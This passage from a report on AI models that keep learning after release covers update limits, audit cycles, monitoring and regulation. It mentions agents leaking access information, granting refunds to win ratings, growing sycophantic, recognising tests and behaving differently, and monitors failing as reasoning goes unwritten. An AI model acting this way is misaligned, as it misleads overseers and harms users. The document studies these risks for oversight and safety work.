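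In-cell learning has two advantages over an ordinary adapter. An engineer may merge an adapter into the main weights to make the model faster, but compressing the merged model then gives a different file from the released one. An in-cell update can be merged and still round back to the released file. In-cell learning was also more stable. At the learning rate the researchers normally used for in-cell learning, an ordinary adapter ruined the model, which then recalled none of the facts.

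Adapters are already in commercial use. According to *In-Cell Learning*, Apple runs a frozen, heavily compressed model with adapters it can swap for different purposes. Being able to remove an adapter doesn't limit how the model behaves while the adapter is attached.

Combining updates can also reduce how many facts the model recalls. The researchers trained two updates separately on different facts and gave each half the room in every gap, so that their sum would also stay within the limits. The model recalled about 40% of each update's facts with that update attached alone, but only 20% with both attached. With four updates, recall fell from 29% separately to 5% together. As with the two notes that together leaked customer records, testing each update separately wouldn't have revealed the problem. Training each update not to affect unrelated text helped when the subjects were different.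 With two such updates, one about medicine and one about everything else, the model recalled 92.9% of the facts with the updates attached separately and 86.6% with both attached.

### Keeping the original in charge

Some designs keep the original model running as a reference and let the learning part change its answers only under certain conditions. GRACE, an earlier method that the researchers tested for comparison, stores corrections in a lookup table and applies one only when a request closely resembles a stored example. On other requests, the model behaves as before. GRACE recalled 91.1% of the facts when the researchers had stored every test question in advance. When they stored corrections for only one type of question, it scored 2.0% on the full test, no better than the original model. The narrow conditions that protect the model's other behavior also prevent it from using a correction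 when a question is worded differently.

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, limit how far each answer may depart from the original model's. A learned component proposes changes to the network's internal activations while it processes an input. A separate checker calculates the worst effect these changes could have on the final probabilities. If the effect is within the limit, the system uses the new answer, and otherwise it uses the original model's. For every possible answer $c$, the result satisfies

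$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \ge e^{-H}\, p_{\text{original}}(c)$$

where the developer chooses $H$ in advance. With $H = 0.1$, an answer that had a probability of 90% keeps at least 81%. This limit holds on every input, including ones that nobody has tested, and the checker doesn't need to know the right answer.

The formula protects likely answers better than it prevents unlikely ones. If the original model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, it gives other answers 99% of the time, and the limit guarantees that this share stays at or above 89.6%. The dangerous answer could therefore rise to 10.4%, about ten times its original rate. The limit also preserves the original model's mistakes, since it protects wrong answers as well as right ones.

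Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez tested the method mainly on graph neural networks, which work with linked data such as papers that cite one another. In sorting papers by subject, the average gain was small, equivalent to raising the probability of the right answer by about 0.65%. With 95% confidence, at most 0.51% of papers went from a right classification to a wrong one. The system took 1.42 times as long as the original network.

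A chatbot would be much harder to limit this way. If the same limit applied to every token it writes, the guarantee for a 100-token refusal would be the product of 100 limits. With $H = 0.1$, the probability of that exact refusal could fall by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The model might still refuse in different words, but the formula wouldn't guarantee it.

The methods compare as follows.

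| | Limits the weights | Limits behavior | Can undo an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof of a declared limit** (*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*) | Yes | No | Only with a saved copy |
| **Certified region** (Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, on average for the tested task | Only with a saved copy |
| **Rounding gaps** (*In-Cell Learning*) | Yes | No | Yes, exactly |
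| **Separate adapter** | Only the original weights, which stay fixed | No | Yes, until someone merges it |
| **Lookup table** (GRACE) | Original weights stay fixed | Yes, for requests that match no entry | Yes, by deleting the entry |
| **Checked answers** (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez) | Original weights stay fixed | Yes, relative to the original model's answer | Yes, by switching off the learned part |

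A developer could combine several of these methods. For example, a company could freeze its language model, store new skills in a removable adapter, and use a small classifier to screen for dangerous requests. The classifier could learn to catch new attacks while staying inside a certified region, which would guarantee that it still caught a certain share of the old ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did something similar with hate speech. The adapter would have no such guarantee, so the company would still have to test the model's behavior each time the adapter changed.

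## Testing and monitoring a system that keeps learning

Limits on the weights protect only the few behaviors a developer has certified, so the developer also has to keep testing a model that learns after release. More thorough testing than Cursor's release tests would continue after release and leave records that an outside auditor could check months later.

### An update cycle that outsiders can audit

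Much of what a system learns never needs to be stored in its weights. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing what a deployed AI system achieves against its costs and failures, recommends storing new information in memory first, where people can still read and correct it. The developer then watches how the system uses the information and moves only what proves stable into the weights.

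For the lessons that do go into the weights, a developer could combine steps from several proposals into one cycle:

1. Record the training data and where it came from, and save the current checkpoint, memory and settings.
2. Train the model and record the hash of the new checkpoint.
3. Test the new checkpoint on a fixed set of old cases and on cases it has never seen.
4. Have someone who didn't build the update approve or reject it, and write down why.
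5. Release it to a small share of users and compare their results with everyone else's.
6. If a measure crosses a limit the developer chose in advance, pause learning and, if necessary, restore the saved state.

The fixed cases in step 3 show whether the update broke something that used to work. They don't cover new kinds of requests, so Abbas and colleagues recommend adding a fresh set for each update.

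Testers also need to look at the individual scores behind an average. When Chen and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-397B to make Thomson, the average of three safety scores rose from 71.4 to 83.6. The whole increase came from political neutrality, which rose from 51.5 to 97.3. The other two scores fell, with robustness dropping from 66.7 to 60.3 and adversarial tests from 95.9 to 93.4.

*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the planning software in self-driving cars, tests a whole series of weight updates with similar care. It scores each update against the checkpoint that started the series, counts the individual cases that got worse, and reports the worst stage. It also repeats the training with a different random seed, because a single run could not show whether a bad result came from the order of the updates or from chance.

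The small release in step 5 mostly catches common failures. Suppose an assistant gets a million requests a day and 1% of them go to the new checkpoint, which then handles about 2,100 requests in five hours. A failure that happens once in 1,000 requests has an 88% chance of appearing in that time, while one that happens once in 100,000 has only a 2% chance.

In step 6, the developer should pause learning before doing anything else, because restoring an old version takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. In that time, a model on a five-hour cycle would have received four or five more updates.

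A cycle like this can also be too strict. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a study of continual learning in agents such as robots, points out that a gate that rejects every update will have a perfect record of blocking harmful ones, but the system will learn nothing. An auditor therefore has to count the useful updates the gate rejected as well as the harmful ones it accepted.

### How much an update can raise the failure rate

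Comparing the old version with the new one gives a simple bound on the damage an update can do. Suppose both versions receive inputs from the same distribution and give different outputs on a share $d$ of them. On all other inputs, the new version fails only where the old one did. Its failure rate is therefore

$$r_{\text{new}} = P(\text{both fail}) + P(\text{only the new one fails}) \le r_{\text{old}} + d$$

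If the old version failed on at most 0.1% of inputs and the new version gives different outputs on 2% of inputs, the new version fails on at most 2.1%. At a million uses a day, the maximum rises from 1,000 failures a day to 21,000. This is the worst case, in which every changed output is a new failure.

The developer can get a much tighter bound by having graders read the changed outputs. Suppose the versions differ on 60 of 3,000 random inputs, and graders read only those 60 new outputs instead of all 3,000 and find no failures. By the rule of three, only the new version fails on at most about 0.1% of inputs. Adding the old version's bound of 0.1% gives a new failure rate of at most about 0.2%. Each of the two 0.1% bounds holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

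This works well for outputs that are easy to compare, such as commands, but badly for ordinary prose. The same model weights produced 80 different answers to one question about Richard Feynman, so comparing texts word for word would flag mostly harmless differences.

Abbas and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the type of outcome. Their drift statistic is

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

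where $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answer it, decline to answer, pass it to a person or authorize an action. A change isn't necessarily bad, but it shows the developer which requests to inspect.

The statistic doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer. If a coding assistant's old version answered every request with secure code and its new version answers every request with insecure code, $D$ is zero because both versions "answer" every time. So $D$ can replace $d$ in the bound only for failures that depend on the type of outcome alone, such as authorizing a payment that needed a person's approval. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and advise developers to score the correctness of answers separately. They present the statistic as part of a conceptual framework and haven't tried it on a real system.

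Even in a complete comparison, the 2% of inputs on which the versions differ could include every request about computer security. The bound also weakens if the developer compares each version only with the one before it. If consecutive versions differ on 0.1% of inputs, the bound after 1,750 updates is 175%, so the latest version could differ from the first on every input.

It is better to compare every version with the last fully tested one. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of their evaluated state, with a new evaluation triggered automatically if they drift too far. Barez doesn't specify the distance. If the developer measures it by $d$ and sets the trigger at 1%, a model that starts with a failure rate of at most 0.1% can't exceed 1.1% before the retest, as long as the mix of requests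 stays the same.

### Too many versions to test

A system that produces a checkpoint every five hours would produce about 1,750 in a year. Running 3,000 trials on each would mean about 5.3 million trials, which is feasible if a program can grade them. If 1,000 customers each had a model that learned separately at this pace, there would be 1.75 million checkpoints and 5.3 billion trials a year.

Stephanie Chan's slides for *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describe an even more demanding case, in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, producing about 263 million versions a year. In another scenario, half of all adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Chan considers current evaluations too expensive to run continually.

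False alarms also multiply. A test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless updates would raise about 18 false alarms a year for one model and 17,500 for the 1,000 customers. Someone has to investigate each one, or the company will start to ignore the alarms.

Chan suggests two kinds of check that might still work and that need less computation. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model runs. Probes can perform about as well as classifiers built from language models, using a fraction of the compute.

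The other is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent cases the same way. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night. The tester doesn't need to know what the laws are, so the test still works after they change. But it can't detect a car that breaks the law equally by day and by night. In February 2026, Chan wrote that nobody had yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably wouldn't be enough.

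### Testing paths of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update would be ideal, but they think it is infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn often and separately for each user. They propose instead testing a system's trajectory, the path its capabilities and propensities follow as it learns.

Before release, evaluators would let many copies of the system learn in a sandbox, a controlled setting that can simulate months of use. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals, they would switch learning off and run ordinary tests.

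For example, evaluators could put 200 copies of Barez's imaginary CodeBot through six simulated months of work with security researchers. If 10 of the copies would write malware by the end, the estimated risk would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 9%. The evaluators could also look for experiences those 10 shared.

Researchers can also use the sandbox runs to train a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts how a deployed copy's behavior will change. Each run shows the system's state at one time, what happened to it next and how it behaved later. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Bigelow and colleagues' tipping-point formula as an early version of this kind of forecasting for learning within a session.

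If a monitor forecasts that CodeBot will start helping with malware in two weeks, the developer can pause learning before then. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect forecasting to be most useful against attackers who steer a system step by step. Mapping the possible outcomes in a sandbox is more useful for estimating how often ordinary use goes wrong.

*SEABench* (2026) tests part of this idea on agents that change their own instructions, memory and tools while their weights stay fixed. It pairs each agent with one that doesn't change. In one example, the agent that had changed itself disclosed access information that the task didn't require, while the unchanged agent kept it private. This comparison helps separate the effects of learning from flaws the agent already had.

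A sandbox test is limited by how realistic its simulated users are, and an agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues also identify two more fundamental problems.

### Small differences and hidden end states

A forecast assumes that two nearly identical systems with nearly identical experiences will behave in similar ways later. In a chaotic system, they don't. A small initial difference $\delta_0$ grows exponentially:

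$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of growth. This is why weather forecasts fail after a week or two even though meteorologists understand the equations well.

Suppose the difference in refusal rates between a simulated copy and a real one starts at 0.1 percentage points and doubles every week. After 6.6 weeks it reaches 10 points, and the simulation is no longer much use as a forecast. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely adds only 3.3 weeks.

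Pacchiardi and colleagues think that AI systems may behave chaotically, but they don't show that any does. A sudden change isn't enough to prove chaos, since researchers can predict some tipping points fairly well. Two runs that start almost identically and then diverge exponentially would be evidence of chaos, but not seeing this divergence wouldn't rule chaos out, however many runs researchers tried.

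The other problem is that a system may have several attractors, which are stable states that it moves toward once it is near them. One copy of a customer-service agent might settle into deciding refunds carefully, and another into granting every request, like the agent that came to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Feedback from happy customers would then make the second copy's habit harder to break.

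If one copy in 1,000 ends up in a harmful state, 300 sandbox runs have a 74% chance of missing the problem. If a million users each had their own copy, about 1,000 of them would get a harmful one. An attacker could also search for inputs that cause the harmful state, and the system might stay in it long after the attack.

### Learning methods that are easier to predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four ways to design systems that avoid these problems. One is a contractive update rule, which makes any two copies more alike whenever they have the same experience. If each update shrinks the difference between their states by 10%, only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 updates. Small errors then fade instead of growing, and copies with the same experiences can't settle into different states.

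But useful lessons fade too. If one copy learned something the other didn't, 50 shared updates would erase nearly all of that difference. A developer who wants a system to remember a lesson for months can't use a rule that contracts this quickly.

A developer can also choose what to reward the system for as it explores. Rewarding curiosity helps it get out of a bad state but makes its path more sensitive to small differences. Rewarding it for avoiding surprises makes the path steadier, but the system may then stay stuck in a bad state. The other two suggestions are to stop a system from learning beyond the period that forecasts cover, and to pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict it. Both are easy to add to an audit cycle, but they depend on how good the monitor is.

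None of the four has had a full trial in a deployed language model, but Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested a related way of keeping a model near its starting point. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on math or programming, and measured 15 aspects of alignment before and after. Training on worked solutions changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, with about as many improving as getting worse. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers changed them by only 1.53 points.

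They then added a penalty to the training on worked solutions:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \beta \times \text{divergence from the original model's probabilities}$$

At the strongest setting, $\beta = 0.5$, the average change on two of the models fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points. The penalty also undid some of the improvements, because it pulls the model toward its original behavior whether that behavior was good or bad.

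The timing of the changes matters for testing. Elcock and colleagues found that one model's score for following instructions was down 7.4 points at the first checkpoint they tested and 11.8 points at the last. Some models became more sycophantic early on and then partly recovered, so testing only at the end would have missed the peak.

### Logs and internal monitoring

Barez also wants developers to log what a model learns after release. They can easily log the training data, as in step 1 of the cycle, but the data may not show what the model learned from it. This was the case with the number sequences that passed on a preference for owls. A log is still valuable after an incident, because investigators can find the update in which a problem began and repeat that update without the suspect data.

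Barez's more ambitious proposal is to monitor a model's mechanisms. Suppose researchers knew the 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests. After each update, they could check whether those features still worked, instead of trying thousands of prompts. This could take little enough compute to run on every batch of updates, and it might reveal damage before the model's behavior changed. In January 2026, Barez acknowledged that the tools for this didn't exist, since interpretability methods relied on the model staying the same.

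By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the leading teams, had moved away from the research that would produce such a list. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

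However, Anthropic hasn't given up on internal monitoring, and Lindsey considers it more urgent than before. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

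Translating a model's internal activity into text has worked better than trying to explain every mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A better reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the activation. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Because the training doesn't directly reward accurate explanations, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

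Lindsey reports that Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations, but doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They would be harder to rely on in a model that keeps learning, because they learn to translate the activations of one version, and an update can change what those activations mean. A developer would have to check the tools after each update, and perhaps retrain them.

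The experiment by Elcock and colleagues is the closest to a trial of Barez's idea. For each of seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, they measured how far apart a model's average activations were for examples with and without the behavior. They then divided the distance after training by the distance before:

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}} \rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}} \rVert_{\text{before}}}$$

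A ratio below 1 means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of example less sharply than before. Changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behavior for all seven concepts, from 0.57 for a preference for coordinating with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. For refusal, the correlation was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.92.

This is encouraging, but a developer couldn't yet rely on the ratio to approve updates. At a correlation of 0.81, it accounts for about two thirds of the variation in refusal. For some concepts the correlation was negative, so a developer would have to determine for each concept whether a higher or lower ratio signals a problem. The models were also small, and the researchers trained each one on a single subject they had chosen.

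The experiment also doesn't show whether internal monitoring gives an early warning, since the correlations compare internal changes and behavior at the same checkpoints. When behavior partly recovered during training, the internal distance from the original model kept growing. A monitor tracking that distance would have kept giving warnings while the test scores improved. Those warnings could be false alarms or signs of hidden damage.

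Output monitors also need maintenance. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor tuned on the released checkpoint may flag requests the system has since learned to handle, and may miss new kinds of failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood even for today's systems.

### When a test becomes a lesson

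Frequent testing creates its own problem because a system that learns from its conversations can also learn from its tests. If CodeBot trains on exchanges in which evaluators approved of its refusals, it may become more cautious only with requests that look like tests. Barez and Chan both warn about learning from tests.

A developer can prevent a system from learning from its tests by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting the copy. This is harder when an outside auditor tests the live service without warning, because the system treats the auditor as an ordinary user. The auditor could give the developer a list of the test conversations afterward, but a model that is updated every five hours may already have trained on them.

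Tests can influence a model even if it never trains on them. Suppose an unsafe update has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck. If the developer tries 14 versions of it, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. Over hundreds of updates, using the same test cases each time will favor models that happen to do well on those cases.

The procedure in *When Validation Stops Learning* offers some protection. The evaluators generate fresh test cases only after the developer has committed to a particular update, and they keep the results of the wider audit out of the learning process. For a language model, the developer could commit by giving the evaluators the new checkpoint's hash. Each decision to accept or reject an update still reveals a little about what the evaluators want, and this information could accumulate over 1,750 decisions a year.

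New test cases don't help if the model recognizes them as tests. Tests such as those by Williams and colleagues, which are built from recent user conversations, are harder to recognize. But a continually learning model trains on those conversations, so the developer would have to set some aside for testing before each update.

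## How law treats a model that changes after approval

Most of the limits and tests described so far are voluntary, but makers of medical devices usually need a regulator's approval to sell a device and may need it again to change one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). The agency has therefore had to decide what happens when an approved model changes.

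### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs new authorization for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining the device's model often could. In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA noted that the AI software it had authorized until then was typically "locked" before sale. Congress later allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without seeking new authorization.

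The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that manufacturers use the plan to describe each planned change, explain how they will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. Manufacturers need to set the pass marks for the tests in advance. FDA advises them to include only a few specific changes that they can verify, and every change has to keep the device within its intended use.

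FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the rules, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to work faster, as long as accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. If retraining makes the system 20% faster and equally accurate, the manufacturer records the change and releases it. If the manufacturer also wants doctors to use a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover dose changes.

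Plans are optional, and the guidance is not binding, but the statute behind it is. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which FDA can seize.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024 and cleared its change plan in November 2025. The clearance record (FDA, 2025) lists three permitted changes: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age or lung function. After any of these changes, Imvaria must show that the new version performs no worse than the previous one, using the statistical standards of the original authorization. Imvaria needs a new filing if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes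 a major change to the intended use.

Imvaria has developed a second version under the plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), who include the company's chief executive, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, which makes the comparison more precise. The new version also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the old model when that information is missing. It recognized 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, up from 34 with the first version, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, up from 188.

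These gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan doesn't require an improvement. The new version passes if the test shows that neither rate has fallen by more than 10 percentage points. That is a generous margin for a first version that found only 41% of cases. To keep small losses from adding up over several versions, the plan also sets fixed minimums from the original study. The software must find more than 30% of cases and clear more than 80% of patients without the disease.

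### Planned releases and automatic learning

Fibresolve's public record describes a company that retrains a model, tests it and then releases it, with no mention of automatic learning. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues stress that they made one planned change "rather than retraining the model freely".

FDA's guidance leaves room for automatic learning. A manufacturer has to state whether people or software will make the changes, how often (from once a year or less to continuously), and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's will adapt to its own patients. FDA promises only to "consider" plans with automatic changes, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those changes. The software would presumably have to run the plan's tests itself and reject any update that failed.

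In practice, manufacturers generally lock their models after authorization, Afdideh and colleagues report. But a frozen model can become less accurate as a hospital's patients or scanners change. FDA's system for reporting harm misses this decline because gradual deterioration doesn't count as a reportable event, according to a review of 943 reports on such devices that Afdideh and colleagues cite. A plan that lets a manufacturer retrain a declining model can therefore make patients safer.

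These plans work for devices like Fibresolve because each device has one task and two error rates. A developer of a general-purpose assistant would have to describe in advance what the assistant might learn from millions of users and choose a pass mark for each behavior that matters.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many more products. It calls an AI system high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually its developer) must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For some products, an outside body does the assessment.

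Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and keeps learning from the recruiters who use it. Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An unplanned change is probably substantial if the software learns to reject older applicants, but probably not if it learns to rank shorter résumés higher and still meets every requirement.

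Article 43(4) also says that changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Act therefore permits automatic learning, but the provider has to describe the changes and explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements. Writing only that the system will learn from experience isn't enough. Afdideh and colleagues think it is still unclear when a change becomes a substantial modification.

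The definition refers to changes in an AI system, and a system includes more than its model. If data in a memory store led the software to start rejecting older applicants, that change could trigger a new assessment even though the weights stayed frozen.

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the ranking software starts with no preference between two equally qualified groups of applicants, and a chance run of interviews teaches it to favor one slightly. Recruiters then interview more people from that group, and the software learns from those interviews. If each round multiplies the group's odds of filling an interview slot by 1.2, its share of interviews rises from 50% to 86% after ten rounds. The duty to address this risk applies even if the provider planned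 the learning and described it in advance.

Responsibility can also move from one company to another. Under Article 25, an employer that substantially modifies the software takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must give the employer information and help. The article applies more clearly to an employer that deliberately retrains the software than to one whose recruiters merely use it.

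These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July and is now in force, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Most systems already on sale by the relevant date stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly afterward, so learning could bring an old system under the Act.

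Medical devices in the EU also have to meet a separate device law, which has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) reports that an update may require a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell models that don't change. The European Commission has proposed adding change control plans to the device law, but they would cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

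### General-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules don't require approval before release, but every provider has to keep technical documentation up to date, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations poses systemic risk, and its provider also has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

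The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat further training by the same provider as part of the original model's life cycle, even after release. The provider's existing duties therefore continue after a weight update, rather than starting afresh as they would for a new model, and the provider of a systemic-risk model can't rely indefinitely on its release-day tests. Under the voluntary code of practice for these models, developers should also update their risk report when a model's capabilities change materially.

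A different company that modifies a model can itself become a provider. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. For most models, the new provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the data it added.

This threshold is awkward for frequent updates. Suppose a company takes over a model that needed $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations and updates it every five hours, using $10^{21}$ operations each time. One update uses a thousandth of the threshold:

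$$\frac{10^{21}}{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 \times 10^{24}} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

The company becomes a provider after 1,000 updates, or about seven months, if the updates are counted together, but never if they are counted separately. Computing power is also a poor measure of risk here, since training on just ten harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.

### California's law and the federal proposals

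In the United States, learning after release can trigger a new duty for developers of general-purpose models under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If a developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk.

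SB 53 largely lets developers decide what counts as a substantial modification. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide. A developer that compared each day's weights with the previous day's might never find a substantial modification, while one that compared them with the version in its last report eventually would. A change in memory alone probably wouldn't require a new report, because the rule concerns versions of the model. Developers must report a critical safety incident however the model came to cause it.

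Three major federal proposals existed in early December 2026, and none was law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's duties would remain.

The three proposals differ in how they might apply to a model that learns:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If every new checkpoint counted as a release, a developer couldn't update a model every five hours. If only the first one counted, later learning would need no approval.
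- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Learning would matter mainly if it made a model dangerous enough for the regulator to block, and if that power extended to models already in use.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could follow a model's learning as it happened. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An injured person might then not have to prove whether a model learned the harmful behavior before or after release.

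Congress could require approval and still allow frequent updates by borrowing FDA's approach and having a regulator approve a plan for changes along with the model. The difficulty would again be describing the changes in advance.

### Wilf-Townsend's argument

The law professor Wilf-Townsend argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that learning in use would weaken the basis of such laws. Both the AI Act and SB 53 use the computing power spent on training to identify the models that need the most oversight. If a model can gain capabilities from its users, its training compute becomes a less reliable guide to how much oversight it needs. An audit before release also becomes less useful, because a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory might later teach its copy something dangerous without intending to. If every user's copy learns separately, there are at least as many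 models as users.

Some scholars would rather regulate a developer's general practices than individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning would weaken this approach too, since important changes would happen after the developer had finished its work.

His argument applies best to copies that learn separately, and much less to Composer, because Cursor makes every update itself and could test, record or withdraw each one. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that his predictions are speculative and that continual learning may turn out to be benign. He wrote before the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but the delay doesn't affect his point.

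### The insurance agent

Wilf-Townsend uses an example with three parties to illustrate the problem of liability. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the product and over time unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

The agent caused the change, but may not have been able to notice it. Suppose the product recommends a higher premium for 20% of white clients and 30% of equally risky Black clients. An agent with 50 clients in each group would see about 10 such recommendations for white clients and 15 for Black clients. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the product treated both groups equally. The software company has more data, but it won't find the problem by combining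 the records of 1,000 agents if only this agent's copy discriminates.

Today the companies that best understand a model also control how it behaves, which makes them the obvious parties to regulate. In the insurance example, the developer understands the model best, but the agent has some control over how it behaves. Making the agent pay would punish someone who couldn't have prevented the harm. Making the developer pay would hold it responsible for a change it didn't make, although it did decide to sell a model that could change in this way. The software company knows the insurance industry and chose to adapt the model for it, so it may be the best placed of the three to test for discrimination.

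European law offers only a partial answer. If the product sets prices for life or health insurance, the AI Act classes it as high-risk, and the software company would normally be the provider. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. According to its preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. But the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination alone, so the agent's clients would have to rely on discrimination law.

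### Possible responses and their privacy cost

Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding the user liable in the easiest case, where the user deliberately trains a model to do something illegal. Even then, the user may be hard to find or unable to pay damages, and it is unclear how much responsibility the developer should share.

Regulators could also require continuous monitoring of each user's copy. In the insurance example, that might mean giving the developer or a regulator access to the agent's conversations, including what clients say about their health and finances. To detect discrimination in real decisions, whoever monitors the agent would also need to know or estimate each client's race. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting more companies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, when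 strictly necessary and with safeguards.

A less intrusive check would be to give the copy of the agent invented clients who differ only in race and compare its recommendations. The tester wouldn't need the real clients' files, though the copy might still reveal something it had learned from them. This method finds only the kinds of discrimination that the tester thinks to test for. If the product uses a client's neighborhood as a substitute for race, changing the race alone won't expose it.

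Another option is to regulate how developers let their models change. A developer might have to keep some safeguards out of users' reach, or allow a copy to learn an insurance agent's preferred style but not how to set premiums. FDA's plans already work roughly this way for medical devices. Restricting learning needs less surveillance than monitoring every copy, but it prevents some useful learning. Wilf-Townsend also doubts that anyone can yet know whether a model can be limited to learning some things and not others.

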